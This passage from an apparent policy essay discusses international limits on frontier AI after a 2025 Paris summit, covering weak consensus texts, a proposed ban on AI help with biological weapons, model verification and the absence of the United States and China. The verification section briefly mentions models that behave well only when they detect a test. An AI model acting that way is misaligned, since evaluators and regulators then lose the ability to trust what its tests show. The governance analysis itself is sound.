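Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews (2025) after the 2025 Paris summit that when many countries draft a text together, the result is often the "smallest common denominator" and "a very weak statement". The evaluation sentence in the Paris Call is a good example, even though its signatories volunteered and mostly agreed with one another.

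If the least willing state in the example insisted on 40 points instead of 20, the company could release the unprotected model, whose range stops at 39, for anyone to download. It might also advertise the model as complying with international law. A weak minimum can therefore be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have asked for a stricter one.

A smaller group of states could reduce the problem by agreeing on a strict limit and leaving it open for others to join. Any member could set stricter rules at home, and members could change the technical annex by majority vote so that one government couldn't block a correction. But a strict agreement with few members would cover fewer developers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that even Japan's prime minister, who took part in the Paris meeting, stressed that states could take different approaches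 to monitoring models. A limit on help with biological weapons is probably the best place to start, because no government defends such help in public. Agreement on autonomous weapons would be much harder.

### Checking models without spreading secrets

A ban on release is easier to verify than most rules for AI, because a release is public. An evaluator anywhere can subscribe to the model and test it. The evaluator could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does, so that inspectors could later check that the company was serving the same model. Models that behave well only when they detect a test are a harder problem, and nobody has a reliable solution. A trial with human novices is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, because the model receives ordinary questions from beginners.

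Checking compliance with rules about what happens inside a company, such as a ban on letting models improve themselves without authorisation, would require much deeper access. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could provide some of that access, but they have no duty to report to a foreign government.

The need for secrecy complicates all of these arrangements. Published test questions soon end up in training data, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would also help others build one. The Paris Call's shared public repository, which could include testing protocols and benchmarking tools, would therefore suit cyber defence and honesty tests better than biology. Governments also worry that a state that learns exactly what a rival's model can do might want the model, and some might prefer not to reveal that their own agencies are using one.

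In the example, the limit and the result are public, the technical body keeps the exercise confidential, and other states learn only that a model has crossed a threshold. By contrast, American officials keep the limit itself secret under Executive Order 14409. An evaluator still has to see everything, and states that distrust each other would have to agree on one they all trust.

### The absence of the United States and China

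Most frontier models come from companies in the United States or China. Neither country signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris meeting.

The EU's approach partly avoids this problem, because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells a covered model in Europe, wherever the company is based. A group of states with large markets could enforce a ban on AI help with weapons in the same way. The ban would have real influence over OpenAI and Google, less over a Chinese developer with few European customers, and almost none over a model that people can download. A company could also keep its most dangerous model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere, and a pandemic started there with the model's help would still reach Europe.

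States have a better chance of agreeing on biological weapons than on AI in general. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and both voted for Resolution 1540. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system. An American official who rejects any global AI regulator could still agree that the existing ban covers biological weapons made with AI, perhaps without using the words "AI governance". China's delegates support regulation by law, but neither government has proposed a limit of this kind. A ban without the two countries would mainly protect against developers who already have the best frameworks.

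### If only the company part arrives

The Seoul summit had already combined the two approaches, but only the companies made much progress on their part. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes how, by the Paris summit of 2025, discussions of risk had been pushed out of the main programme and organisations presented company safety frameworks in nearby hotels.

The Paris Call could go the same way. Participating developers can start on shutdown mechanisms and evaluations immediately, while governments have agreed to recognise needs, strengthen arrangements and explore a mechanism. Libnanews notes that the Élysée gave neither a timetable nor penalties. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to make AI a priority of his country's G20 presidency in 2027, which would at least give governments a date to discuss it. But experiments on public opinion suggest that voluntary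 programmes reduce support for strict laws, especially when a whole industry joins. If the companies' part of the Call succeeds, the governments' part might therefore become less likely.

cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a related objection from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed. He would rather enforce existing European law and the laws against computer intrusion now, with billions in fines or prison for executives. For intrusions like OpenAI's, this is a strong alternative, because the laws exist and someone broke into real systems. It does less for biological weapons, where the point is to act before there is a victim, though the AI Office could use its powers over risk assessment.

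CeSIA draws the opposite conclusion from the same delay. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, it argues for an agency that would set common red lines and verify compliance, because it expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It cites a statement by 145 professors at German universities who also want binding rules and an international agreement.

The two approaches are compatible if states pass the prohibition first and define the test later. A national parliament could pass the one-sentence ban on weapons help and set a deadline for regulators to publish the test. Until then, a company's own threshold could serve as provisional evidence of what a careful developer would do, and a regulator could act against a company that ignored its threshold. Other countries could copy the ban and later recognise one another's evaluators. Companies that say they want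 binding rules could help by stating in their frameworks now that a regulator's limit will override their own, and that they will follow it even if competitors do not. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to rewrite their provisions on competitors.
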